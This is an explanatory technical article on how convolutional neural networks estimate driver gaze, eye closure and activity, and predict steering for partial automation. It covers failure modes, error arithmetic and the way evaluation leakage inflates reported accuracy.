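# Convolutional neural networks for driver monitoring and steering-angle prediction: reliability and failure modes

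## The two cameras and what a convolutional network does with their images

A driver monitoring system uses a camera, illumination and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and gives a warning if not. Steering-angle prediction uses an image of the road ahead to compute how far the steering wheel should turn. Many new cars do both, with one camera facing the driver and another facing the road. The classic tool for analyzing either camera's images is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses into a prediction.

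openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from the company comma.ai, has both halves in one product. According to the *openpilot Documentation*, it keeps a car centred in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, and while it does so a second camera watches for a distracted or sleeping driver.

### What each camera delivers

The cabin camera usually works in near-infrared light, which is just beyond the visible range and can illuminate a face at night without dazzling the driver. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British vehicle standards agency, attributes the spread of these cameras partly to EU law, which has required a distraction warning in all new vehicles since July 2026.

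A cabin network normally outputs details of the driver's face, head and actions rather than a label such as "attentive" or "distracted". *Low-Latency Embedded Driver Monitoring System with a Multi-Task Neural Network* (Scribano, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) describes a CNN that takes a colour image cropped to the face and returns 209 numbers in one pass. Of these, 196 are the coordinates of 98 points on the face and three are the angles of the head. The rest give the opening and visibility of each eye, the state of the mouth, and whether the driver is using a phone or smoking. A separate rule-based unit tracks these numbers over time and classifies the driver's state as "safe", "low awareness" or "danger".

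The network that processes the road camera's images can output a single number, such as the steering-wheel angle. PilotNet, NVIDIA's 2016 steering CNN, instead outputs the inverse of the turn's radius, which does not depend on a particular car's geometry. Newer networks tend to output more. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a comma.ai network that outputs a desired curvature (the same inverse radius) and a desired acceleration; other software works out what the steering must do to achieve them. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an openpilot model to output eight future positions of the car over the next four seconds.

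Partial automation uses both cameras. The standard SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, says that the features in current consumer vehicles support an attentive driver but do not replace one. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the human must watch the road and be ready to take over. The US road safety regulator NHTSA describes the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". The driver must be ready "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A Level 2 system may steer wrongly without any sign that it is doing so, which leaves the human as the only backup.

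Early Level 2 cars monitored the driver by measuring torque on the steering wheel. Some drivers defeated this check, for instance by attaching weights to the wheel, and a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is watching the road. Manufacturers then began selling hands-free driving systems, such as GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, and, as Deans and colleagues recount, the industry moved to cameras. The cabin camera can also be used to control the car directly. Under the *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* from IIHS, the US insurers' safety institute, a car that has stopped behind traffic should not set off again by itself if the driver is not looking at the road.

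The two safeguards in this arrangement may not fail independently. If the steering network errs on one kilometre in a thousand and the driver is inattentive and unwarned on one in a hundred, independent failures would coincide on one kilometre in 100,000. But *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, warns that automating the driving task itself encourages distraction and sleepiness. Low sun can also spoil the view of the road and cast hard light on the driver's face at the same time.

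### Convolution

To a computer a grey image is a grid of numbers, commonly from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, or channels. A filter, also known as a kernel, is a much smaller grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, writes down the sum, moves the filter along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the feature map. With x for the image, w for the filter, b for a constant known as the bias and c for the channel, the value at position (i, j) is

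y(i, j) = b + Σ w(m, n, c) · x(s·i + m, s·j + n, c)

where the sum runs over every cell (m, n) of the filter and every channel. The number s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between one position and the next. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the size of the result. For an image W pixels wide, a filter k wide and a border of p zeros on each side, the feature map has a width of

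⌊(W + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3 × 3 filter with stride 2 and a border of one zero thus turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a map of 112 × 112. A larger stride saves computation and discards positional detail, which matters when the thing to be measured is an eyelid a few pixels high.

Convolution suits images because each output depends on only a few neighbouring pixels and the same weights are used across the whole image. The 3 × 3 filter needs nine weights, whereas a layer that connected every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every cell of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion. The filter also responds to a lane marking in the same way on the left of the image as on the right.

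A filter of three weights, [−1, 0, 1], is enough to show how this works and how light can break it. On a row of pixels with the values 50, 50 and 200 it gives −50 + 0 + 200 = 150, a strong response to the step from dark to bright. (In signal processing, convolution proper flips the filter first, which would give −150. Dumoulin and Visin note that the difference disappears when the network learns its own filters.) Suppose now that the light changes and that the camera's values rise and fall in proportion to it, up to the ceiling of 255:

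| Light | Pixel values | Filter response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 50, 200 | 150 |
| Half | 25, 25, 100 | 75 |
| Four times | 200, 200, 255 | 55 |
| Six times | 255, 255, 255 | 0 |

Halving the light halves the response. Dividing each pixel by the average of the three corrects this, so the filter gives 1.5 in both the first row and the second. In a real camera, brightening a dark image also multiplies its noise and rounding errors, but the edge can still be detected. At four times the light, the brightest pixel is saturated and the contrast at the edge has shrunk. At six times, all three pixels are saturated, and no later step can recover the edge because a blank white wall would have produced the same three numbers.

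### From filters to layers

Each filter detects one pattern, so a convolutional layer applies many filters and stacks their feature maps. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function, most often one that replaces every negative value with zero. Without such a function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Some networks also pool, keeping only the largest or the average value in each small window, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in the image.

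In each further layer, a value depends on a wider patch of the original image. After two 3 × 3 layers with stride 1, that patch is 5 × 5 pixels, or 7 × 7 if the first layer has stride 2. Early layers typically respond to edges and spots of contrast, and later ones to combinations of these, such as the outline of an eye or the border of a lane. The last layer reduces these features to the required outputs.

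Car computers have limited capacity, so designers reduce computation where they can. Scribano and colleagues build on MobileNetV2, a network family that reduces computation by splitting a convolution into two steps. The first step applies a separate filter to each input channel, and the second mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters. For 3 × 3 filters with 32 channels in and 64 out, an ordinary layer has 18,432 weights and the split version has 2,336. Their three networks range from about 125,000 to 2.3 million parameters. The vision encoder in the openpilot model that Gao and colleagues adapted has 352.9 million, over a hundred times as many as the largest of Scribano's networks.

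### Training

Nobody designs the filters. Training begins with random weights, or with weights from an earlier network, and adjusts them on examples whose right answer is on record. A loss function L measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes, and backpropagation computes it for all weights by working from the output back to the image. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gao and colleagues used a refined version of this rule, processing 128 samples at a time with an initial learning rate of 0.00003 for the main network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training images, without checking whether they respond to the driver's eyelids or to an accidental feature of the recording.

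What counts as wrong depends on the kind of output. Classification chooses among fixed categories. The network computes a score z for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scribano and colleagues use it for three classes: normal driving, phone use and smoking. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one image is

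L = −ln p(correct class)

The loss is 0.41 if the driver was driving normally and 2.41 if the driver was smoking. It grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. A drawback of softmax is that the probabilities must add up to 1 even when none of the categories applies. If the driver is eating a sandwich, this network still has to divide the probability among "normal", "phone" and "smoking".

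Regression predicts a quantity, such as a head angle or a steering angle. The standard loss is the mean squared error over N examples,

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

with ŷ for the prediction and y for the recorded value. An error of 2° costs 4 and an error of 10° costs 100, so training works hardest on the large misses. Squared error also favours averages. Where a road forks and half the recorded drivers steered 10° left and half 10° right, the single prediction with the lowest loss is 0°, straight at the divider. Designers know this. Goff and colleagues train their network to give five alternative trajectories, so that it need not blend them into one.

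### Mixed designs and closed ones

Few driving systems in 2026 use only a CNN. Many combine convolutional layers with a transformer, a type of network that compares every part of its input with every other part and so directly links distant regions of an image or moments in time. For the cabin camera, the OpenVINO collection of ready-made networks includes one with a convolutional encoder that condenses each video frame into 512 numbers. The model then uses transformer methods to classify about a second of video as texting, drinking, reaching behind or safe driving. For the road camera, Goff and colleagues pass images through FastViT, which also combines convolutional and transformer layers, and then through a small transformer that covers the last two seconds.

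*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a broader move from the early steering CNNs to transformer-based models trained on data from whole fleets. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving model built purely from transformers, without convolution. The model comes from valeo.ai, the research arm of a large car-parts supplier.

It is mostly unknown which of these designs a given production car uses, although openpilot is an exception. Even in research, Scribano and colleagues found that the earlier cabin networks most like theirs were closed source and trained on private data. Deans and colleagues interviewed suppliers and fleet operators, but could say little more about the commercial systems than that they use "forms of machine learning". They found no independent performance data for the aftermarket systems they reviewed.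 If a published CNN fails on drivers in sunglasses, that is a good reason to test a commercial system with sunglasses, but it doesn't show that the commercial system fails in the same way.

### Three kinds of failure

Occlusion and distribution shift cause many of these networks' failures. Occlusion occurs when an object, clothing, dirt or water covers part of what the camera needs to see, for example a mask over the mouth or mud on the windscreen. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it receives in use. Training lowers the average loss over one collection of images, which does not guarantee a low loss on images of another kind, such as those from a new camera position or a first snowfall. Nebot and Berrio Perez point to rare traffic situations, which are sparse or absent in recordings of ordinary driving. A steering network can also cause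 distribution shift through its own errors. A small error moves the car closer to the kerb than human drivers usually go, so the next image is unfamiliar and the next error may be larger. Goff and colleagues treat this compounding as a central difficulty of learning to drive from recordings.

The two conditions often occur together but need different remedies. A masked face is a distribution shift if the training set contained few masks. Adding masked faces to the training set will help the network locate the eyes and head, but no amount of such data will let it detect a yawn hidden by the mask.

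Failures fall into three kinds. In the first, the image lacks the information the network needs, as with the saturated pixels or the covered mouth. This is dangerous because the network still returns a number. To guard against this, Scribano and colleagues' CNN estimates whether each eye is visible as well as how far it is open, so the rest of the system can disregard a value for an eye behind dark glasses.

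In the second kind of failure, the information is in the image but the network processes it incorrectly. This can happen with the half-lit edge. Suppose the filter has a bias of −100 and the next step sets negative values to zero. In full light the result is 150 − 100 = 50. In half light it is 75 − 100 = −25, which becomes zero, so the edge is lost even though it is visible in the image. Rescaling the pixel values or training on darker pictures could fix this.

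The third kind is a wrong conclusion from a correct reading. The system of Scribano and colleagues measures each driver's normal eye opening at the start of the trip and compares later values with it, on the stated assumption that the driver is alert at the start. Someone who gets in already drowsy may set a drowsy baseline, and the system can then wrongly classify the driver's state even if every later eyelid measurement is accurate. A correct gaze direction doesn't prove attention either, since a driver can look at the road while their mind wanders. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem on the road side when they sent their network's planned positions straight to a simulator's controller. When a plan demanded harder braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller steered instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. They put a layer of rules between the network and the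 controller.

More training data helps mainly when the network misreads an image. If the image lacks the necessary information, the system needs better optics, more light or another sensor. If the system draws the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, it needs different rules. Drivers can't easily tell these three failures apart, because a missing warning may be due to glare on a pair of glasses, a misjudged eyelid or a threshold set too high. If the system is closed, an outside investigator may have little more evidence than the driver.

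## How a network estimates gaze, eye closure and driver activity

A driver monitoring system usually judges whether a driver is attentive in several steps. It finds the face in the image, then locates points on the face, then estimates the angle of the head, the direction of the gaze and the opening of the eyelids. Each step depends on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can make all the later estimates wrong. Some networks skip most of these steps and classify the whole cabin image by activity, such as phoning, drinking or safe driving.

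### From exposure to landmarks

For each frame, a near-infrared lamp lights the face while the camera's sensor collects light for a few milliseconds to form a grey image. The camera typically captures 30 frames per second, which is only just fast enough to track eyelids. *Real-Time Eye Blink Detection using Facial Landmarks* (Soukupová and Čech, 2016) reports that a blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, so the shortest blinks span three frames.

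Older eye trackers calculated gaze directly from such an image. The lamp leaves a bright reflection on the cornea, and the position of the pupil relative to that reflection shows where the eye is pointing. The method can be very precise, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* that it needs dedicated hardware and a calibration for each person. Vora, Rangesh and Trivedi (2018), in *Driver Gaze Zone Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that outdoor light interferes with it and that the jolts of a moving car make the calibration hard to maintain. Most research has since moved to networks that learn to estimate gaze from the appearance of the face and eyes.

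A face detector first outputs a rectangle around the face. The software crops the image to this rectangle and scales it to the input size of the next network, often 224 × 224 pixels. Scaling cannot add detail that the camera did not record. In a wide-angle view, the rectangle may also enclose the passenger's face, and the later steps can then describe the passenger instead of the driver even if they all work perfectly.

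A landmark network then locates points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. Some networks output coordinates, while others output a heatmap for each point, a grid whose highest value marks the most likely position. *An Occluded Stacked Hourglass Approach to Facial Landmark Localization and Occlusion Estimation* (2018) describes a network that produces 68 heatmaps and also estimates which points are hidden. Drowsy people rub their eyes and cover their mouths when they yawn, and a wrong guess about a point hidden by a hand can distort both the drowsiness measure and the head angle.

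Early gaze estimators ran several detection steps in sequence, and often one of them failed. *Driver Gaze Region Estimation* (2015) cites one pupil detector that reached 83% accuracy on eyes with reflections and another that reached 87% with the camera off to one side. Vora and colleagues report that in an earlier study of 40 drivers, by Fridman and colleagues, the software failed to find the face or the pupil in 40% of the labelled frames. Even modest losses compound across steps. If face detection works on 99% of frames, landmark detection on 95% and pupil detection on 87%, and the failures are independent, the system delivers a full result on 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.87, or about 82%, of frames. Real failures tend to overlap, because the same glare can defeat all three steps, so the total may be a little higher, but the missing frames then come in runs. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for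 Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) deals with such runs, in which the tracker has lost the head and returns no gaze.

### Head pose and gaze direction

Head pose consists of the head's position and three angles: yaw (left and right), pitch (up and down) and roll (tilt towards a shoulder). A common way to find it is to fit a three-dimensional model of a face to the landmarks. If Xᵢ is the place of landmark i on the model and uᵢ its place in the image, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

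Σ ‖uᵢ − π(R·Xᵢ + t)‖²

where π stands for the camera's projection of a point in space onto the image. Every landmark enters the sum, so one badly misplaced point can turn the whole head. Other networks, including the one by Scribano and colleagues, output the head angles directly.

Head pose alone is a rough guide to gaze, since a driver can check the speedometer by moving only the eyes. Horizontally, the gaze angle is roughly the head angle plus the angle of the eyes within the head. If the head is turned 10° to the right and the eyes 10° to the left, the driver is looking straight ahead. If the software adds the two angles, a 3° error in head pose becomes a 3° error in gaze. Cao and colleagues instead use a transformer that extracts features from the whole face, rescales them according to the head angles, and then computes the gaze.

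The output is usually a yaw and a pitch, which together define an arrow of length 1 pointing away from the eyes. To score the network, researchers measure the angle between the predicted arrow ĝ and the true arrow g. With the arccosine in radians, *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) gives this as

error = arccos(ĝ · g) × 180 / π

and averages it over the test images. An error of 3° sideways combined with 3° vertically comes to about 4.2°.

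Researchers often use eye-tracking glasses to establish the true gaze direction, but the glasses have errors of their own. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) measured these errors on the road by having a driver look at the number plate of another vehicle and say aloud which one it was. Only 41 usable scenes remained after manual checks, but few other methods establish where a driver on a real road was looking.

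### From degrees to inches

On MPIIFaceGaze, a collection of face images recorded outside cars, the network of Cao and colleagues has a mean error of 4.06°. Rounded to 4.1°, and taking 36 inches (91 cm) as the distance from the eyes to the instrument panel, the error on the panel is

36 × tan(4.1°) ≈ 2.6 inches (6.6 cm)

Suppose the driver is looking at the road through the bottom of the windscreen, 2 inches above the edge of the instrument panel. An error of 2.6 inches downwards puts the estimated gaze on the instruments, and the system may count an attentive driver as distracted. The same error upwards can make the system count a look at the speedometer as a look at the road. This mistake is more dangerous because the system misses a real distraction.

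Errors inside cars are larger. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LISA*, tested a modified CNN on two driver datasets and reported mean errors of 5.39° on Look Both Ways and 7.05° on IVGaze. A rough calculation of the effect at the border assumes that errors follow a bell curve, are equally likely in every direction, and have the stated mean size.

| Mean error | Error at 36 inches | Wrong side of the border, gaze 2 inches from it | Wrong side of the border, gaze 5 inches from it |
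|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1° | 2.6 inches | 17% of frames | 0.8% of frames |
| 5.39° | 3.4 inches | 23% of frames | 3% of frames |
| 7.05° | 4.5 inches | 29% of frames | 8% of frames |

Averaging over several frames would reduce these percentages if the errors varied randomly from frame to frame. It would not remove a constant offset, such as when the network estimates one driver's gaze 4° too low all day.

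Progress has been uneven across the two datasets. Ma and colleagues list an error of 7.09° on IVGaze for GazePTR, a network from 2024, so two years of work reduced the error by 0.04°. GazePTR and the newer network differ more on Look Both Ways, 6.05° against 5.39°. ResNet-18, an older, ordinary CNN, has errors of 8.02° on IVGaze and 6.41° on Look Both Ways.

At 30 metres, an angle of 4.1° spans about 2.1 metres, more than the width of most cars. It is therefore easier to tell from a cabin camera that the driver is looking at the road than to tell which car the driver is looking at. Cao and colleagues tried to identify what the driver was looking at by matching the gaze to objects in the road camera's image. In the laboratory they identified the right target 96.27% of the time. On Look Both Ways, after a separate calibration for each recording, the figures were 79.92% for objects that matter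 to driving and 85.58% for the road itself.

### Gaze zones

Many systems need only the gaze zone. A system can find it by extending the estimated line of gaze until it meets a surface in a three-dimensional model of the car. Alternatively, a CNN can learn to classify the image by zone without computing an angle.

In 2018, Vora and colleagues trained CNNs to sort images of drivers into seven classes: windscreen, left, right, centre console, rear-view mirror, speedometer and closed eyes. The experiment is old, but few later ones show the mistakes in such detail. Ten people drove two cars. Seven of them supplied the training images and the other three supplied the test images. The best network, which received only the upper half of the face, averaged 95.18% accuracy across the classes. It recognised every glance to the right, which involves a large turn of the head, but only 89.21% of glances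 at the speedometer. It assigned 5.79% of speedometer glances to the windscreen, the neighbouring region.

Fine detail strongly affected the scores. AlexNet, whose first layer has filters of 11 × 11 pixels, scored 88.91% on the upper half of the face. It scored only 62.21% on a wider view of the driver and surroundings at about the same image size, which made the eyes tiny. SqueezeNet, the winning network, has much smaller filters and fell only to 89.37% on the wider view. Enlarging that image from 224 to 625 pixels a side brought SqueezeNet's score back up to 92.13%, without the need for a face detector.

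The team also ran an older chain on the same images. It computed head angles and eye measurements from landmarks and passed them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. That chain scored 68.76% and misclassified 27.81% of speedometer glances as windscreen glances. Vora and colleagues attribute the errors to misplaced landmarks and to eye measurements that varied between people and camera positions. Landmark networks have since improved, so the result is stronger evidence against this chain than against chains in general. Chains also have the practical advantage that an engineer can inspect each intermediate result to see where it went wrong.

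A zone score also depends on what the researchers accept as correct. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) distinguishes strictly correct frames, where the estimated zone matches the true one, from loosely correct frames, where a neighbouring zone is accepted. The windscreen and the instrument panel are neighbours, so a network can confuse the two and still be marked loosely correct, although this is the confusion that matters most for distraction. Zones are also close together where drivers look most. *From Laboratory to Road* analysed 30 minutes of driving and found that about 80% of gaze fell within a window 40° wide and 20° high.

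### Eyelid opening and PERCLOS

The landmarks around the eye also show how far it is open. Soukupová and Čech use six of them: p₁ and p₄ at the corners, p₂ and p₃ on the upper lid, and p₆ and p₅ directly below on the lower lid. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) is

EAR = (‖p₂ − p₆‖ + ‖p₃ − p₅‖) / (2 · ‖p₁ − p₄‖)

For an eye 30 pixels wide whose lids are 9 pixels apart at both places, the ratio is (9 + 9) / (2 × 30) = 0.30. When the lids are 3 pixels apart, it is 0.10. The ratio stays the same when the driver moves the seat back, because the eye's width and the gap between the lids shrink by the same factor in the image.

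Small landmark errors can make an open eye register as closed. Soukupová and Čech describe good detectors as having an average error below 5% of the distance between the eyes. In the example, that distance would be about 60 pixels, so 5% is 3 pixels. If the network places both points on the upper lid 3 pixels too low, a fully open eye gets (6 + 6) / 60 = 0.20, which is the threshold they tested for a closed one. They also found larger errors on closed eyes than on open ones, probably because a landmark detector that fails tends to output open eyes, which would make a sleeping driver look awake.

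PERCLOS turns the opening of the eyes into a measure of drowsiness:

PERCLOS = (time with the eyes at least 80% closed / length of the window) × 100%

At 30 frames a second, a one-minute window has 1,800 frames. If the eyes are at least 80% closed in 180 of them, PERCLOS is 10%.

Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS*, a US government brief from 1998, describes an experiment in which 14 men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and researchers counted slow or missed responses as lapses. Trained people, rather than software, judged eyelid closure from video, and glare made the recordings of four men unusable. For the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, and its average was the highest of all the methods tested. This is good evidence that eyelid closure indicates sleepiness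 over a 20-minute period, but weaker evidence that it can be used to warn a driver about the next minute, because every method predicted lapses less well minute by minute.

#### Squinting, small eyes and downward glances

A simple eyelid threshold misclassifies several other things as sleep. Soukupová and Čech found that theirs failed when people narrowed their eyes while smiling or turned their heads to the side. If the driver with an open-eye ratio of 0.30 has a shut-eye ratio of 0.05, the eyes are 80% closed at 0.10 but only 40% closed at 0.20. If this driver squints into low sun for 10 seconds of a minute, with a ratio of 0.18, the squint adds 17 percentage points to that minute's PERCLOS with a threshold of 0.20 and nothing with a threshold of 0.10.

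*Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection* stresses that eye size also differs between people. If a driver's open eyes have an aspect ratio of 0.22, a fixed threshold of 0.20 leaves almost no margin. In *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems*, Balasubrahmanyan and Akbar Badusha (2026) have the system learn a threshold for each driver. This should help with small eyes but not with squinting, which changes from minute to minute.

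Looking down lowers the upper eyelid, as closing the eyes does, so a network can confuse the two. In the 2018 experiment by Vora and colleagues, the ResNet50 network classified 15.19% of glances at the speedometer as closed eyes. The best network made this error on 2.28% of them.

Measurements across several frames can separate some of these cases. Soukupová and Čech gave a second classifier the eye aspect ratios from 13 successive frames, a little under half a second, and it detected blinks far more reliably than the plain threshold did in their harder test videos. The ratio recognisably falls and rises during a blink but does neither during a long squint, which may still look much like a drooping lid within half a second.

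#### Why the warning comes late

PERCLOS is slow to reflect a long eye closure partly because it is averaged over a window. If a driver's eyes are shut for two seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres, but a one-minute PERCLOS rises by only 3.3 percentage points. *A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention* (2015) describes an early system that used near-infrared light for night driving and a three-minute window, over which the same closure adds 1.1 points. A shorter window reacts faster but gives more weight to each squint and each landmark error.

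The rest of the delay arises because drivers are sleepy for a while before they start having long eye closures that a camera can record. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* found that closures of more than two seconds occur mostly at high levels on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a standard rating of sleepiness. Earlier changes are subtler. *Eye-blink parameters detect on-road track-driving impairment following severe sleep deprivation* (2019) examined measures such as closure duration and the ratio of a blink's size to its speed in ordinary drivers on a track. It compared severe sleep loss with a normal night's sleep, a difference much easier to detect than the gradual onset of drowsiness during one drive.

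The ratings used to test drowsiness detection are themselves uncertain. When *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* used drivers' own ratings as the reference, the measures detected 64% to 74% of drowsy periods and raised false alarms in 22% to 32% of non-drowsy periods. Detection rates were higher when it used researchers' ratings instead. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from drivers who misjudge their own sleepiness.

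Many cars monitor drivers for fatigue without a camera. According to Deans and colleagues, these systems detect steering movements characteristic of fatigue and often also take account of the time of day and the length of the journey. Under partial automation the car does the steering, so steering movements provide little evidence of fatigue and the eyelids matter more.

### Classifying the whole cabin

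Gaze and eyelid measurements give little information about what the driver's hands are doing. An activity-recognition network uses an image of the driver's upper body or the whole cabin to classify the activity as, for example, phoning, drinking or safe driving. It needs no landmarks, so errors in locating the eyelids don't affect it. But it produces few intermediate results to check, and it may have learned to identify phoning by the shirt of a driver who often phoned in the training images rather than by the phone.

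A CNN can estimate driver activity from a single frame. Lerch, Majer and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-modal Video Representation Alignment for Robust Self-supervised Driver Distraction Detection* that such networks achieved notable accuracy in controlled experiments. But a single frame is often ambiguous. A hand beside the mouth may be holding a cup, covering a yawn or scratching a chin, and a still image of a bottle cannot show whether the driver is picking it up or putting it down.

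A video CNN extends the filter through time. With t for the frame, and leaving out the stride, the convolution becomes

y(t, i, j) = b + Σ w(l, m, n, c) · x(t + l, i + m, j + n, c)

A 3 × 3 filter that covers three frames has 27 weights per channel instead of nine, and it can respond to a hand moving upwards but not to one moving downwards. Other designs, such as the OpenVINO network mentioned earlier, use a transformer to combine frames. Combining frames requires more computation and adds a delay while the system collects enough of them.

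Lerch and colleagues tested video networks on Drive&Act, a dataset with 34 activities, and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for each activity. If 90% of the frames show normal driving, a network that always answers "normal driving" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 3%. I3D, a video CNN from 2017 trained on labelled examples, reached 72.9% on infrared video. Their own method, which learns mostly without labels, reached 57.3%. These results come from the camera position used in training, and I3D did far worse from other positions. Some activities in Drive&Act are also hard to tell apart, so the 72.9% average doesn't show how often a network would miss a particular activity, such as a phone call.

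Drivers can also do things that nobody thought to include in the list of classes. *Real-Time Driver Monitoring Systems through Modality and View Analysis* (2022) uses a dataset, DAD, whose test videos contain activities absent from the training videos. In its original form, the test only requires classifying driving as normal or anomalous. This suits a warning system, which needs to detect that something is wrong more than it needs to identify what the driver is holding.

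The datasets differ widely in what they record. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2025) collected gaze data with dashcams for *DashGaze*. In *Occlusion-aware Driver Monitoring System using the Driver Monitoring Dataset*, Cañas, Diez and colleagues (2025) built a system that identifies the driver, estimates the gaze region and detects a covered face. They trained separate models for colour and infrared images. The colour models performed better, but a car needs infrared at night.

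| Dataset | What it contains | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Vora and colleagues' drives | 47,515 labelled frames; ten drivers, two cars | Gaze zone |
| Look Both Ways | Video of face and road; 28 people; gaze from head-worn trackers | Gaze direction |
| IVGaze | 44,703 images; 125 people; head pose and gaze | Gaze direction |
| DashGaze | Over 900,000 frames; 28 drivers; ten hours | Gaze direction and point on the road |
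| Driver Monitoring Dataset | Colour and infrared images of drivers | Several, including gaze region and distraction |
| Drive&Act | Over 9.6 million frames; six cameras; colour, infrared and depth | 34 activities |
| DAD | Driver video from several views; unfamiliar activities in the test set | Normal or anomalous driving |

Ranking networks across these rows makes little sense because a 95% score on seven zones and a 73% score on 34 activities measure different things, and gaze errors may be in degrees or pixels. Frame counts can also mislead because successive video frames are nearly identical, so 900,000 frames of 28 drivers contain far less variety than 900,000 separate photographs would.

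### Cognitive distraction

*EyeCue* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) divides distraction into manual (hands off the wheel), visual (eyes off the road) and cognitive (thoughts elsewhere). A cabin camera can capture the first two, but the third may not show in any single image of the driver.

Cognitively distracted drivers tend to keep their gaze within a smaller area than attentive drivers do. But the same gaze can mean different things depending on what is on the road. Staring at a traffic light is sensible while waiting for it to change, whereas staring at a parked car while driving past may be a sign of distraction. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the driver's gaze with video of the road. They tested the method on CogDrive, a set of 3,662 clips they assembled from four existing datasets. It distinguished distracted from attentive driving with 74.38% accuracy, compared with 50%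 for random guessing, and beat 11 other methods by more than 7 percentage points.

The labels are also uncertain, because a recording does not show what the driver was thinking. In this test, the method used recorded eye-tracking data and video from the driver's point of view instead of gaze estimates from an ordinary cabin camera. A cabin camera's error of 5° or 7° would often be too large to show whether the driver was looking at the traffic light or at the parked car beside it.

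## Accuracy on unfamiliar drivers, vehicles and cameras

Networks that classify a driver's activity often score above 99% in published tests. In a production car, they have to work on drivers who were not in the training images, and the cabin and camera position may also be new. Accuracy usually falls in those conditions, sometimes to the level of guessing. Many published tests don't detect this drop because the same drivers appear in both the training and test sets.

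### How the same driver ends up in both sets

Data leakage occurs when information from outside the training set gets into training, so the test overstates how well the network will do on new material. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) reports that duplicate samples, neighbouring moments of one recording and images of the same person commonly appear on both sides of a split. Leakage causes no visible error, but unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between classes are signs of it.

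The State Farm dataset, which a US insurance company released for a competition in 2016, is very prone to this problem. It has 22,424 labelled images of 26 drivers in ten classes, such as safe driving, texting with the right hand, drinking and reaching behind. *Cognitive Deep Machine Can Train Itself* (2016) notes that each driver has one video, in which the seat, the driver's body and the dashboard barely move. On average, each driver contributes about 86 nearly identical images to each class.

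If researchers assign 80% of these images at random to training and 20% to testing, each of a test image's two neighbours in the video has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Almost every test image also shows a driver who appears in the training images doing the same thing in the same clothes. A program that found the most similar training image and copied its label would therefore score very well without being able to recognise a phone.

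Mofid, Bayrooti and Ravi (2020), in *Keep Your AI-es on the Road*, tried both kinds of split with the same network. They took ResNet-50, a CNN already trained on the everyday photographs of the ImageNet collection, and trained new final layers on State Farm. With a random 80/20 split, the results "seemed too good", and they did not publish the score. They then picked five drivers at random, put all their images in the test set and trained on the other 21. On this subject-independent split, the network had an F1 score of 0.577. F1 combines precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of a class's images that the network finds):

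F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *C-DIRA* (Inoshita, 2025), MobileNetV3, a small standard CNN, reached an F1 of 0.995 on a random split of State Farm. The gap between this score and the 0.577 from Mofid and colleagues is only a rough guide to the effect of leakage, because the networks differ, Mofid and colleagues trained only the last layers of theirs, and another choice of five test drivers could have changed their score noticeably. But their own result fell from suspiciously good to mediocre when they changed the split.

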